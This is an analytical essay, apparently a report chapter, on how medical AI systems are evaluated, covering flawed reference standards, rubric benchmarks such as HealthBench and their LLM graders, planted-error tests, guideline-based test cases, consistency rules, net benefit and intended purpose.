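Suppose, for example, that a physician and a system each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 4% of patients with the disease and both raise a false alarm for the same 0.25% of healthy patients. Suppose that the actual figures are 15% and 3%. Applying Hui and Walter's method to two clinics then gives the following results.

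| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of physician and of system | 80% | 94% |
| Specificity of physician and of system | 95% | 98% |
| Prevalence in the first clinic | 10% | 11% |
| Prevalence in the second clinic | 50% | 44% |

The method counts most of the shared errors as correct answers. Its estimates reproduce the observed proportions exactly, so checking the fit does not reveal the problem. If the system copies the physician every time, the two never disagree, and the method estimates that neither makes errors.

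Errors can coincide even without shared training, because some cases are hard for everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined magnified skin images that AI models consistently misclassify. Dermatologists' agreement with the recorded labels, measured by kappa, was 0.08 on these images, compared with 0.61 on ordinary ones. Poor image quality explained only part of the difference.

A third test of a different kind, such as a biopsy, would help. Three tests in two populations give 14 independent proportions for eight unknowns, and the extra proportions can show that two tests share errors. But the third test must not depend on the first two, and doctors usually order a biopsy because someone has already seen something suspicious.

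### References that the system helped to set

Sometimes the reference standard includes the system's own answers. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* compared a commercial program with 11 radiologists on X-rays of 50 dogs and cats. According to a critical commentary by Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), the study took the majority opinion as correct and counted the program as one of the voters.

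On contested findings, a voter's score can rise considerably when its own vote helps set the reference standard. If two radiologists and a program all guess at random between "normal" and "abnormal", and the majority sets the standard, the program appears to be right 75% of the time, because it is outvoted only when both radiologists oppose it. The advantage shrinks with more voters. The radiologists' own votes seem to have counted in the same way, so the circularity probably raised everyone's scores and does not by itself explain why the program did well against them.

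Joslyn and colleagues make two other objections that seem at least as serious. The study also used the program's answers to decide which findings were ambiguous, so a mistake by the program could make an easy finding look like a hard one. And 84% of the findings were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would have been right 84% of the time. The actual program detected only 69% of the abnormal findings.

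A less obvious circularity arises when experts re-examine only the cases where the system and the original doctor disagree. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, did this with scans of 3,316 patients suspected of having a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The program and the radiologist's original report agreed for all but 95 patients, and the researchers accepted all the shared answers as correct. Two readers reviewed the 95 disputed scans, and a third settled any disagreement between them.

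| | Original report | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Embolisms missed | 60 | 23 |
| False alarms | 9 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Compared with scoring the program against the original reports, this procedure can only raise its measured accuracy, because only its apparent errors are rechecked and some may turn out to be correct answers. Against the original reports alone, the program's sensitivity would have been about 95% and its specificity about 98%.

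Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recheck the cases where the program and the reports agreed, but argue that errors common to both would not have changed the comparison. They are right about which of the two did better, but shared misses would make both reported sensitivities too high. If the program and the reports had missed the same 50 small clots, their sensitivities would have been 90.5% and 85.7%. Rereading a random sample of the 3,221 agreed cases would have given some idea of how many such clots there were.

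The comparison depends on the readers of the 95 disputed scans, who could see both the report and the program's output. They agreed with the program in 69 cases. Some of these may be clots that anyone would recognise once a program had pointed to them, but in others the marking may have led a reader to see a clot that was not there. Hiding the source of each answer, as the MYCIN evaluation did, would have reduced this problem.

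Chandra and colleagues' corrections to the physics problems are one-sided in the same way if they rechecked only the solutions that Astra's answers contradicted. This matters less for the physics problems, because two independent calculations are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. However, the calculations may not have been fully independent, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

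### When the standard itself is disputed

All these methods assume that each case has a right answer, even if nobody knows it. *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) warns against treating labels as objective when the knowledge behind them is uncertain. Endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, is an example of such uncertainty.

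Doctors long regarded keyhole surgery, with a laboratory examination of the removed tissue, as the definitive test. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The problem with the 'truth'*, report that recent European and Australasian guidelines no longer do so, and that no single standard has replaced it. Each candidate misses something different:

| Possible standard | What it can miss or get wrong |
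|---|---|
| Ultrasound or MRI | Often misses superficial disease, and depends heavily on the skill of the person reading the scan |
| What the surgeon sees | Can miss clear lesions, and disease hidden inside an ovary or under scar tissue |
| Laboratory examination of tissue | Impossible if the surgeon burns the lesion away or leaves it in place, and some typical lesions do not meet the criteria |

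A program that finds deep disease on an MRI scan may therefore be wrong by the surgical standard and right by the imaging standard. More readers or better statistics cannot settle which standard to use. A latent class model would produce an answer, but its "disease" would be whatever pattern best explained the three sets of results, and doctors would still have to decide whether that was the condition they wanted to detect. The tests are also far from independent, because the laboratory examines only tissue the surgeon chose to remove.

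The choice of standard also determines which patients are in the test. Surgeons operate mainly on people who probably have the disease, so a test against surgical findings includes few of the mild or early cases where an earlier diagnosis might help most. Scans are easier to collect from a wider population, but doctors rarely scan people without symptoms.

Deslandes and colleagues discuss three alternatives. Developers could compare a scan-reading program only with experts who read the same kind of scan. The results are simple to interpret, but the program will inherit those experts' errors. Developers could also combine scans, surgery, tissue and symptoms into one label, which resembles how doctors reach a diagnosis but requires someone to decide what to do when these sources conflict. Or they could use what later happens to the patient as the reference, though in endometriosis symptoms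 are a poor guide to the extent of the disease.

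## Partial specifications: rubrics, guidelines and consistency rules

Testers can check a program that reads scans by comparing its label with a reference label. They can't check a chatbot's reply to a patient against a single reference answer, because the reply may run to several paragraphs and many different replies would be acceptable. Test developers instead write partial specifications, which describe only parts of the target behaviour. They may list what a good reply to a particular patient should contain, turn published guidelines into test cases, or state how the answers to two related patients should compare. Like the rules on doses and contraindications, these specifications accept some wrong answers, and a list based on someone's idea of a good answer can also reject acceptable ones.

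### From a conversation to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to make AI models fail and from common health searches. After the conversations were filtered for relevance, realism and consistency, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation.

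Each criterion carries points, positive for something desirable and negative for an error or a risk. The grader, which is another language model, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. The score for the conversation is

score = sum of the points of all criteria met / sum of all positive points

The worked example in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test that anyone can run, is about a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The table shows scores for the reply in that example and for a hypothetical worse reply that ignores her fear of needles and invents a fact.

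| Criterion | Points | Reply in the example | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends asking a health professional about dosing | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Explains things in too technical a way | −2 | 0 | 0 |
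| **Total out of 22** | | **22 (100%)** | **8 (36%)** |

A model's overall result is its average over all conversations. One conversation can score below zero, but the overall result can't.

Points can offset each other. A reply that did everything right except for one invented fact would score 14/22, or 64%. One that invented nothing but left out both the monitoring and the needles would score 41%. Whether the first reply deserves the higher score depends on what it invented. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends limiting the score after a serious safety error, so that good points elsewhere can't make up for it. It cites a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80 to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42% of the most important ones. That study had 184 criteria but only five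 cases, all deliberately difficult.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, deal with scattered points in another way. Their Chinese test has 2,500 cases with 30 unweighted criteria each, and a reply earns nothing until it meets ten of them:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

A reply that meets nine criteria scores 0, one that meets ten scores 5%, and one that meets twenty scores 52%. GPT-5.2, the best of 11 models, met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 32.9% by this formula. The threshold prevents a reply from getting credit for meeting only a few generic criteria, such as a polite tone and a disclaimer. But every criterion counts the same, so a reply that meets twenty still scores 52% even if it doesn't tell the patient to go to hospital.

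### What it means to outscore the physicians

Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at ten criteria because physicians' answers met about that many. They had physicians answer 285 of the cases and a separate group of physicians grade the answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%, even though physicians had also written the criteria.

The results on HealthBench were similar. Inspect Evals lists a score of 13% for physicians who answered without AI. Physicians who could start from replies by September 2024 models scored 31%, and those who had replies by April 2025 models scored 48%. The April 2025 models alone scored 49%, so editing their replies no longer raised the score.

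In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test of how models answer clinicians' questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes 525 cases, each with criteria written by physicians. In each case, a model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third come from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The physicians who supplied the human baseline had unlimited time and could use the web.

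| Who wrote the replies | Score on HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

A rubric, like the graded ratings of CaBot, can place a system above the experts, even when members of the same profession wrote the criteria. A physician who lists everything an ideal reply might contain will think of more than they would put in an actual reply.

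The lead shows that the model's replies contain more of what physicians say they want. This is probably partly because physicians usually write short notes about the next few steps, while a model can easily list every test and precaution. Lack of time can't explain the physicians' scores on HealthBench Professional, but they may write briefly even when they aren't rushed. But the choice of cases probably lowered the models' scores, since some cases came from attempts to make models fail.

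*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports some evidence that doesn't depend on a rubric. A separate panel of physicians compared 3,500 replies written by models and by physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physicians' on every quality it judged, including accuracy, and found that the model missed warning signs less often. This makes it hard to attribute the model's whole lead to the scoring formula. But OpenAI does not say whether the panel knew who had written each reply, and fuller replies may get higher ratings from readers as well as higher rubric scores.

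OpenAI also has an advantage over the physicians who wrote the baseline replies. It works with more than 260 physicians, whose feedback informs how ChatGPT answers health questions and also becomes the criteria in its tests. As far as anyone knows, the baseline writers had no such help in finding out what the criteria would reward.

### How well the grader agrees with physicians

All the model scores so far depend on a language model as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, the original grader for HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is not a demanding standard, because physicians grading the same reply against the same criterion disagreed more than a fifth of the time.

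Two later studies report an F1 score averaged over the two possible verdicts, "met" and "not met", so that a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether a reply met a criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan. Two physicians independently graded one reply per case, and a group that included physicians then settled their disagreements.

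| Comparison | ClinConsensus | JHealthBench-L |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with other physicians | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| General-purpose grader with physicians | 0.76 (GPT-5.1) | – |
| Grader trained on physicians' verdicts, with physicians | 0.83 | – |
| General-purpose grader with the adjudicated verdicts | – | 0.85 (Qwen3.8-27B) |

A grader can agree well with physicians and still give much lower scores. GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, yet it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Because GPT-5.1 is so much stricter, replacing it with physicians would raise every model's score considerably, but probably wouldn't change the ranking much.

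Results on HealthBench also depend on the grader. Inspect Evals ran it with a smaller grader, GPT-4o mini, on samples of 250 conversations. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5%, compared with 60% in OpenAI's results. On the hardest part of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. The samples and the models' settings may explain some of these differences, but comparing HealthBench scores from different graders is unsafe.

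By a rough estimate, the grader in JHealthBench-L matched the adjudicated verdicts about as well as a single physician would have. Its kappa against those verdicts was 0.70. The kappa between individual physicians was lower, at 0.51, but it compares one fallible physician with another. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria. If they made errors independently and equally often, each was right about 86% of the time, because both would then be right on 74% of the criteria and both wrong on 2%. The grader's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to about 85% agreement here.

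Even perfect agreement would show only that the grader applies the criteria as physicians do, not that the criteria are right. Hisada and colleagues found that defects in HealthBench itself accounted for more than a third of the problems they corrected. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions. In another case, a reply received +7 under one criterion and −10 under another for the same advice to stop a medicine. A good grader will apply both criteria and deduct three points overall, and two physicians using the same list will agree on that deduction.

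The adjudicated set could not have revealed much about missing criteria either. The physicians who graded the replies reviewed the criteria in the same session and gave verdicts only on the listed criteria.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI replies to test rubrics for missing criteria. They took o3's replies to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change a diagnosis or the patient's care. The same grader then scored the original and altered replies using the same rubric.

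The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the comparison as

discrimination = share of pairs where the original scores higher + half the share of ties

A value of 1 means that the original always wins, and 0.5 is chance level. HealthBench reached 0.599, roughly the value that would result if, for example, 60% of pairs tied, the original won 30%, and the version with the planted error won 10%. HealthBench Professional scored barely above chance. It averages about two criteria per case, while the HealthBench sample averaged more than eleven, so there are fewer criteria for an error to violate. The 15-point lead over physicians on HealthBench Professional is therefore weak evidence about how often either side makes a dangerous mistake.

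Rubrics did best with errors their authors could foresee, such as telling a patient with an urgent problem to wait. On HealthBench, the original won most of the time for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors rubrics detected worst, though clinicians readily agreed that these matter. In the insulin example, no criterion states a correct dose, so a reply that recommended a hundred times too much could still earn all 22 points unless the grader happened to count the dose as fabricated information.

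A better grader would help less than one might expect. When Farrow and colleagues repeated part of the test with two other graders, ties were still the most common result. It mattered more whether a criterion named the fact altered by the error. When they removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics in a separate experiment with 490 pairs of right and wrong answers, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

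Adding a criterion for each known type of error catches more of them, but it also creates false alarms. Graders often flagged genuine studies as invented, especially recent ones that they had not seen in training. Checking each claim against web searches flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, but it also flagged claims as unsupported in 55% of the original replies. Nobody had checked whether the originals were correct, so some of these may have been real errors.

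The planted errors may differ from those models make naturally. They are probably easier to find in some ways, because each contradicts an otherwise consistent reply, and harder in others, because the model that inserted them was told to leave everything else unchanged.

### Longer replies and training on rubrics

A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Completeness is the most common category in HealthBench, with 39% of the criteria. The rubric penalises some faults, but it rarely penalises a reply for wasting the reader's time.

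OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adjusts HealthBench and HealthBench Professional scores for length because extra text raises them. OpenAI measured this effect by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. Replies of 2,000 characters keep their score. For every 500 characters beyond that, a model loses 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and shorter replies gain points at the same rate.

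| Model | Average length in characters | HealthBench before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.3 Instant scores three points lower than GPT-5.1 Instant without the adjustment, and the same with it. The adjustment is sensible but crude, because it deducts as much for an extra paragraph that explains a warning sign as for one that repeats earlier content. Taken literally, it would also give an empty reply about 12 points.

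Rubrics create a bigger problem when developers use them in training, rewarding a model for meeting the criteria. This does raise scores. In *ClinAlign* (2026), one of two HealthBench scores rose by 6.3 points after training on automatically written rubrics and by 10.4 points when physicians had revised them. Some of the gain may well reflect better medical answers. But the model also learns what criteria usually ask for, and it isn't penalized for errors that no criterion mentions. Farrow and colleagues cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which this kind of training made replies more complete but less factually accurate.

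Keeping the test's criteria out of the training data gives only partial protection, because criteria written by similar physicians will have similar gaps. Planted errors and independent fact checks are more useful here, since they test for what the rubrics leave out.

### Test cases made from guidelines

Having physicians write criteria is expensive, but guidelines already set out what doctors should do for many kinds of patient. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) turns these guidelines into tests automatically. It uses 354 articles from the US edition and 82 from the international edition of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work in which each article covers one condition.

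First, a language model extracts the possible diagnoses, tests and complications from an article and converts its treatment advice into a decision tree. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, one branch gives unstable patients an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm, and another gives stable patients drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots. After checks against the article, the model invents patients for each branch and records what the article recommends for them. A second check compares each invented patient with the article and sends faulty ones back.

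This produced 32,621 cases from the US articles, and the main test uses 3,200 of them. Following every branch includes patients with unusual contraindications or complications that physicians might not think of if asked to come up with cases themselves.

A grader gives each treatment plan one of four marks: acceptable, a minor deviation that is safe, a moderate deviation, or a major deviation such as an unsafe dose. It can accept an equivalent drug that isn't named in the article. On 200 plans written by AI, the grader gave the same mark as physicians in 178 cases. Physicians found a major deviation in only one of the 200 plans, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of whether the grader would detect a dangerous plan.

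Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash produced acceptable plans in 83.1% of cases on its own, and in 96.2% when it could read the relevant part of the article. On a set of 200 cases, nine primary care physicians produced acceptable plans 50.5% of the time, and 70.0% after seeing an AI's recommendation. Only 2% of their first plans had major deviations, and most of the rest left something out. More than half of the cases were from hospital or specialist care, outside the physicians' usual work. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of grading may reward long checklists, so the physicians' low score has some of the same causes as on HealthBench.

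A test made from guidelines can't cover what the guidelines leave out. Each article deals with one main condition, though its decision tree may allow for some others. If a patient has gout and failing kidneys, neither article fully covers the case, since a common anti-inflammatory treatment for gout can damage the kidneys further. Older patients often have several such conditions. Guidelines also can't specify what a particular patient would prefer. The test cases supply all the findings at the start, so they don't check whether a system would ask for them.

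Where evidence is scarce, BMJ Best Practice gives expert opinion. The test then still depends on a panel, but it doesn't include the panel's individual votes or show whether its members disagreed. A test made this way in 2001 would have repeated the old advice on peanuts.

Guidelines also conflict. Bergamaschi and colleagues found enough differences between the US and international editions to write 731 pairs of cases in which the right plan depends on the country. On average, models did 11.1 percentage points worse on the international version. They sometimes used local references, such as the British emergency number, but still applied American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment.

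Rubrics can also penalize correct answers when they are used outside the country they were written for. Hisada and colleagues describe a HealthBench case about chest pain, written for Brazil, whose machine-translated rubric still required the Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a Japanese user to call 119, the correct number in Japan, and its reply scored 51% on the translated rubric and 84% on one adapted for Japan. Of 54 replies from 18 models, none met the translated emergency-number criterion and 48 met the adapted one.

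Most of this was not visible in the average scores. Moving from the translated to the adapted test raised them by only 2.7 points and left the ranking of models largely unchanged. But when the grader scored identical replies, its verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. Its verdict also changed on 7.3% of the criteria that had stayed the same, so perhaps ten of the 17.7 points were due to the new wording.

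For the 731 pairs, testers can use the edition that applies where the patient lives. That doesn't settle conflicts between two guidelines for the same country, or between a guideline and a doctor with a good reason to depart from it. In these cases, both plans may belong to R.

### Rules that link two answers

Testers can sometimes find an error without knowing the right answer. For example, the sines of 40 and 140 degrees are equal, so a tester who knows neither value can still check that a program returns the same result for both. Software testers use the term "metamorphic relation" for a rule like this, which states how the outputs for related inputs must compare.

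Let u(x) be the urgency that a system assigns to patient x, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Two plausible rules are

u(x with an irrelevant detail added) = u(x)

u(x with a graver sign added) ≥ u(x)

The table applies the rules to three imaginary systems. The first rule concerns the second patient, who differs from the first only in preferring tea to coffee. The second rule concerns the third patient, whose fever and stiff neck could mean meningitis.

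| Patient | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache since this morning | Stay at home | See a doctor this week | See a doctor this week |
| The same, and prefers tea to coffee | Stay at home | Stay at home | See a doctor this week |
| The same headache, with fever and a stiff neck | Emergency department | Stay at home | See a doctor this week |
| **Rules broken** | None | Both | None |

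The rules show that system B is faulty without an expert having to decide how urgent an ordinary headache is. But system C also passes, because it gives everybody the same answer, and an answer that never changes can't change for a bad reason or become less urgent. It would pass any number of such tests and still leave a patient with meningitis waiting for days.

A rule that the urgency must rise for the third patient would catch system C. It would not catch a system that told the first two patients to stay at home and the third to see a doctor this week. That system raises the urgency in response to the more serious sign, but the urgency is still far too low. Such rules constrain how answers differ from each other, so a system can satisfy them while assigning too low an urgency to every serious case.

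Experts still have to decide which details are irrelevant. A preference for tea is clearly irrelevant, but recent travel or a patient's age could matter a great deal. The first rule is strictly necessary only when just one level of urgency is acceptable. If R allows both staying at home and seeing a doctor for this headache, a system that gives different advice to the tea drinker has given two acceptable answers. It is still behaving arbitrarily, and many people would object if the detail were the patient's accent or postcode.

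Medical educators have long used a related exercise, the script concordance test. The test-taker reads a case and a possible diagnosis, then receives one new piece of information and rates how much it raises or lowers the probability of the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Jiang and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models in 2025. The models did substantially worse than on ordinary multiple-choice exams. They chose the extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely.

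A neutral rating is correct when the new information is irrelevant, so the pattern suggests that models treat some unimportant details as if they mattered. The first rule is meant to catch this failure. But the script concordance test is more demanding than a metamorphic relation because it compares the size of each change with an expert panel's ratings. The panel's mistakes therefore affect the test's results, a problem that a simple rule about direction would often avoid.

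Testers can also apply such rules to graders. By planting errors in replies, Farrow and colleagues in effect tested the rule that a reply must score lower after someone adds a mistake to it. They didn't need to know whether the original replies were right, and the rubrics broke the rule each time they gave both versions the same score, which happened often. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested the opposite kind of rule, that irrelevant changes should not affect the mark. Their grader gave the same mark 95.5 to 97% of the time when they altered the order of the prompt or the length of the plan, compared with 98.5% when they repeated the grading with no change. Some of the differences after the alterations were therefore random variation.

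The rules can catch more errors when testers combine them with a few cases whose answers are known. If a panel agrees that a patient with a headache, fever and a stiff neck belongs in an emergency department, then by the second rule so does the same patient with a seizure, a spreading rash or growing confusion. One expert judgement therefore gives testers several test cases, and system C fails all of them.

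## Whose judgement counts, and how costs enter it

Few people would object to a system that sends a patient with a headache, a fever and a stiff neck to an emergency department. It is less clear how cautious the system should be about an ordinary headache. Sending more people to hospital catches more of the rare serious illnesses, but it also causes wasted journeys, unnecessary scans and longer queues. Experts can estimate how often each of these will happen. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how bad one considers each error, and patients, doctors and hospitals may disagree about that because they aren't harmed by the same errors.

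### Net benefit

Medical statisticians describe this trade-off with a threshold, t, the lowest probability of disease at which a person would choose to act. Someone who would have a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer, but not at 4%, has a t of about 5%.

At the threshold, acting and waiting are equally attractive. Among 100 people with a 5% risk, the good that biopsies do the five who have cancer must therefore equal the harm they do the other 95. That makes one unnecessary biopsy 5/95, or 1/19, as bad as finding a cancer is good. The general ratio is t/(1 − t), and the net benefit of a system tested on n patients is

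net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (ill people the system flags), and FP is the number of false positives (healthy people it flags).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. System A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, so it finds 95 of the 100 and raises 180 false alarms. System B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it finds 80 and raises 45 false alarms.

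| t | False alarms as bad as one missed case | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | **0.086** | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.018 | **0.061** | −0.286 |

A net benefit of 0.086 is equivalent to finding 86 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Each system makes the same errors in every row, and only t changes. A finds 15 more cases than B but raises 135 more false alarms, or nine for each extra case. A is therefore better than B only for someone who would accept more than nine false alarms to find one more case. When t is above about 35%, using A is worse than doing nothing.

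Accuracy also implies a choice of t, though few people notice it. A is right for 81.5% of patients and B for 93.5%, but comparing them this way treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to setting t at 50%. Hardly anyone would wait until their risk of cancer reached 50% before having a biopsy.

The formula has three limits. Its counts of true and false positives include any errors in the reference standard. It gives every false alarm the same weight, although one patient may need only a second blood test and another an operation. It also does not account for capacity: A flags 275 people and B flags 125, so a hospital that can scan only 200 cannot follow up all of A's alarms, whatever its patients would prefer.

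### What each group can see

The groups that judge a medical system differ in what they know about it and what they want from it. The table simplifies these differences.

| Group | What it can observe | What it often cannot observe | What it tends to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Whether they understood the advice, and what happened to them afterwards | What would have happened with different advice | Advice they can follow, with few missed illnesses and little unnecessary treatment |
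| Clinicians | The patient, the system's output and sometimes the eventual diagnosis | Patients who go elsewhere or never return | Information they did not already have, and few interruptions |
| Hospitals | Totals, such as alarms, waiting times, costs and complaints | Whether a particular answer was right | Safe care with the staff and money available |
| Regulators | The manufacturer's evidence, and incidents that people report | Most everyday use | Benefits that outweigh the risks for the stated use |

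Even the clinician at the bedside may be unable to tell whether advice was good. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive-care clinicians AI recommendations for treating real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on past patients' records to recommend whichever of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs should lead to the fewest deaths. But clinicians see the result of only one course of treatment per patient, and some patients die even when every decision was the best available.

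Some of the clinicians ignored the recommendations, some relied on them, some accepted or rejected each one as a whole, and some "negotiated", following one part while rejecting or delaying another. A hospital that recorded only whether its staff had followed the advice would miss this negotiation. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the system but did not seem to make them follow its recommendations more often.

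Clinicians' acceptance of a system is also weak evidence that it is useful. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that hospital staff accept programs that warn of sepsis partly because the warnings are easy to ignore. A doctor may be content with such a program even if the hospital doubts it is worth the money.

### Patients and clinicians as raters

Researchers who ask both patients and clinicians to rate AI answers often ask them to rate different qualities. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated answers to about 30 clinical questions on ease of understanding, trust and supportiveness of tone. Medical professionals rated accuracy, style and precision of language. Because the two groups rated different qualities, a difference between their ratings doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree.

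*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) has some of the same weakness, but its results are more informative. Five physicians, mostly residents, and ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 rated the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and barely distinguished between them.

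For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find an answer harder to understand when physicians had rated it more accurate and complete, so a hospital that chose answers by physicians' ratings alone might give patients text they can't follow. For Gemini, laypeople trusted answers more when physicians considered them more accurate, which suggests that lay opinion can sometimes be a guide to accuracy. The study had only 15 raters, none of them taking part as patients, and these patterns could easily change in a larger one.

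In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated chatbot and physician answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on five-point scales. They scored the chatbot higher for completeness (4.5 against 3.4) and empathy (4.1 against 3.2). They found the chatbot's answers slightly too long and the physicians' too short. Patients can judge these qualities by reading an answer, but they would need other knowledge to notice a wrong fact.

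The result was very different in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where evaluators at three levels of expertise compared ChatGPT's advice on drug treatment with physicians'. Each preferred the physicians' answer in at least 68 of 70 cases. Depending on the evaluator, between 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers contained false information, compared with 6% to 17% of the physicians'. The two studies used different questions and answers, so the contrast between them doesn't establish that patients fall for errors that professionals catch. Even the beginner-level evaluator preferred the physicians' answer in 69 cases.

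When both groups judge the same quality, they often agree. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier studies, found that chatbots' answers usually matched or exceeded physicians' for empathy, whether the raters were patients, clinicians or other people. The average advantage was about one standard deviation. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, both health professionals and other people rated explanations of end-of-life care. Texts that physicians had revised from an AI draft scored 1.1 points higher for empathy than texts physicians had written alone, but only 0.3 points higher for medical validity.

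The length of an answer may also affect how clinicians rate it. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists gave an AI answer of about 290 words a median of 5 for comprehensiveness and a human answer of about 55 words a median of 2.

Much of the apparent conflict between patients and clinicians may therefore come from researchers asking them different questions. A better design would include at least one question for both groups, such as whether they would want a relative to act on the answer. If their ratings still differed, researchers could ask each group why.

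### Intended purpose

Under medical device law, a manufacturer must state what its product is for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 calls this the intended purpose and defines it as the use the manufacturer describes in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The manufacturer must show that the device performs as intended and that its benefits to patients outweigh its risks in that use. American law has a similar concept called intended use.

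The stated purpose can change which system is fit even when the error counts stay the same, so evidence that a system is fit for one use does not show that it is fit for another. Suppose a hospital uses system B to move suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. The 20 ill patients whom B fails to flag will wait longer, but a radiologist will still read their scans. If the hospital instead uses B to clear scans that nobody else will read, those 20 people go home without a diagnosis. Each miss now does far more harm, so t should be lower, and system A may become the better choice.

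The purpose also determines who should use the system in a test. A skin program for dermatologists needs a test with dermatologists. If the manufacturer sells the same program to the public, it has to find out whether ordinary people can take a usable photograph and understand the result, which high ratings from doctors would not show.

But the manufacturer chooses the purpose, and has a reason to choose a narrow one that is easy to support with evidence. People may then use the product for something else. Many chatbot users ask about symptoms, for example, whatever the terms of service say about diagnosis. A disclaimer gives little protection to a company that advertises its chatbot as a diagnostician, because the EU definition includes promotional material. The disclaimer also doesn't validate the chatbot for people who ignore it and seek a diagnosis.

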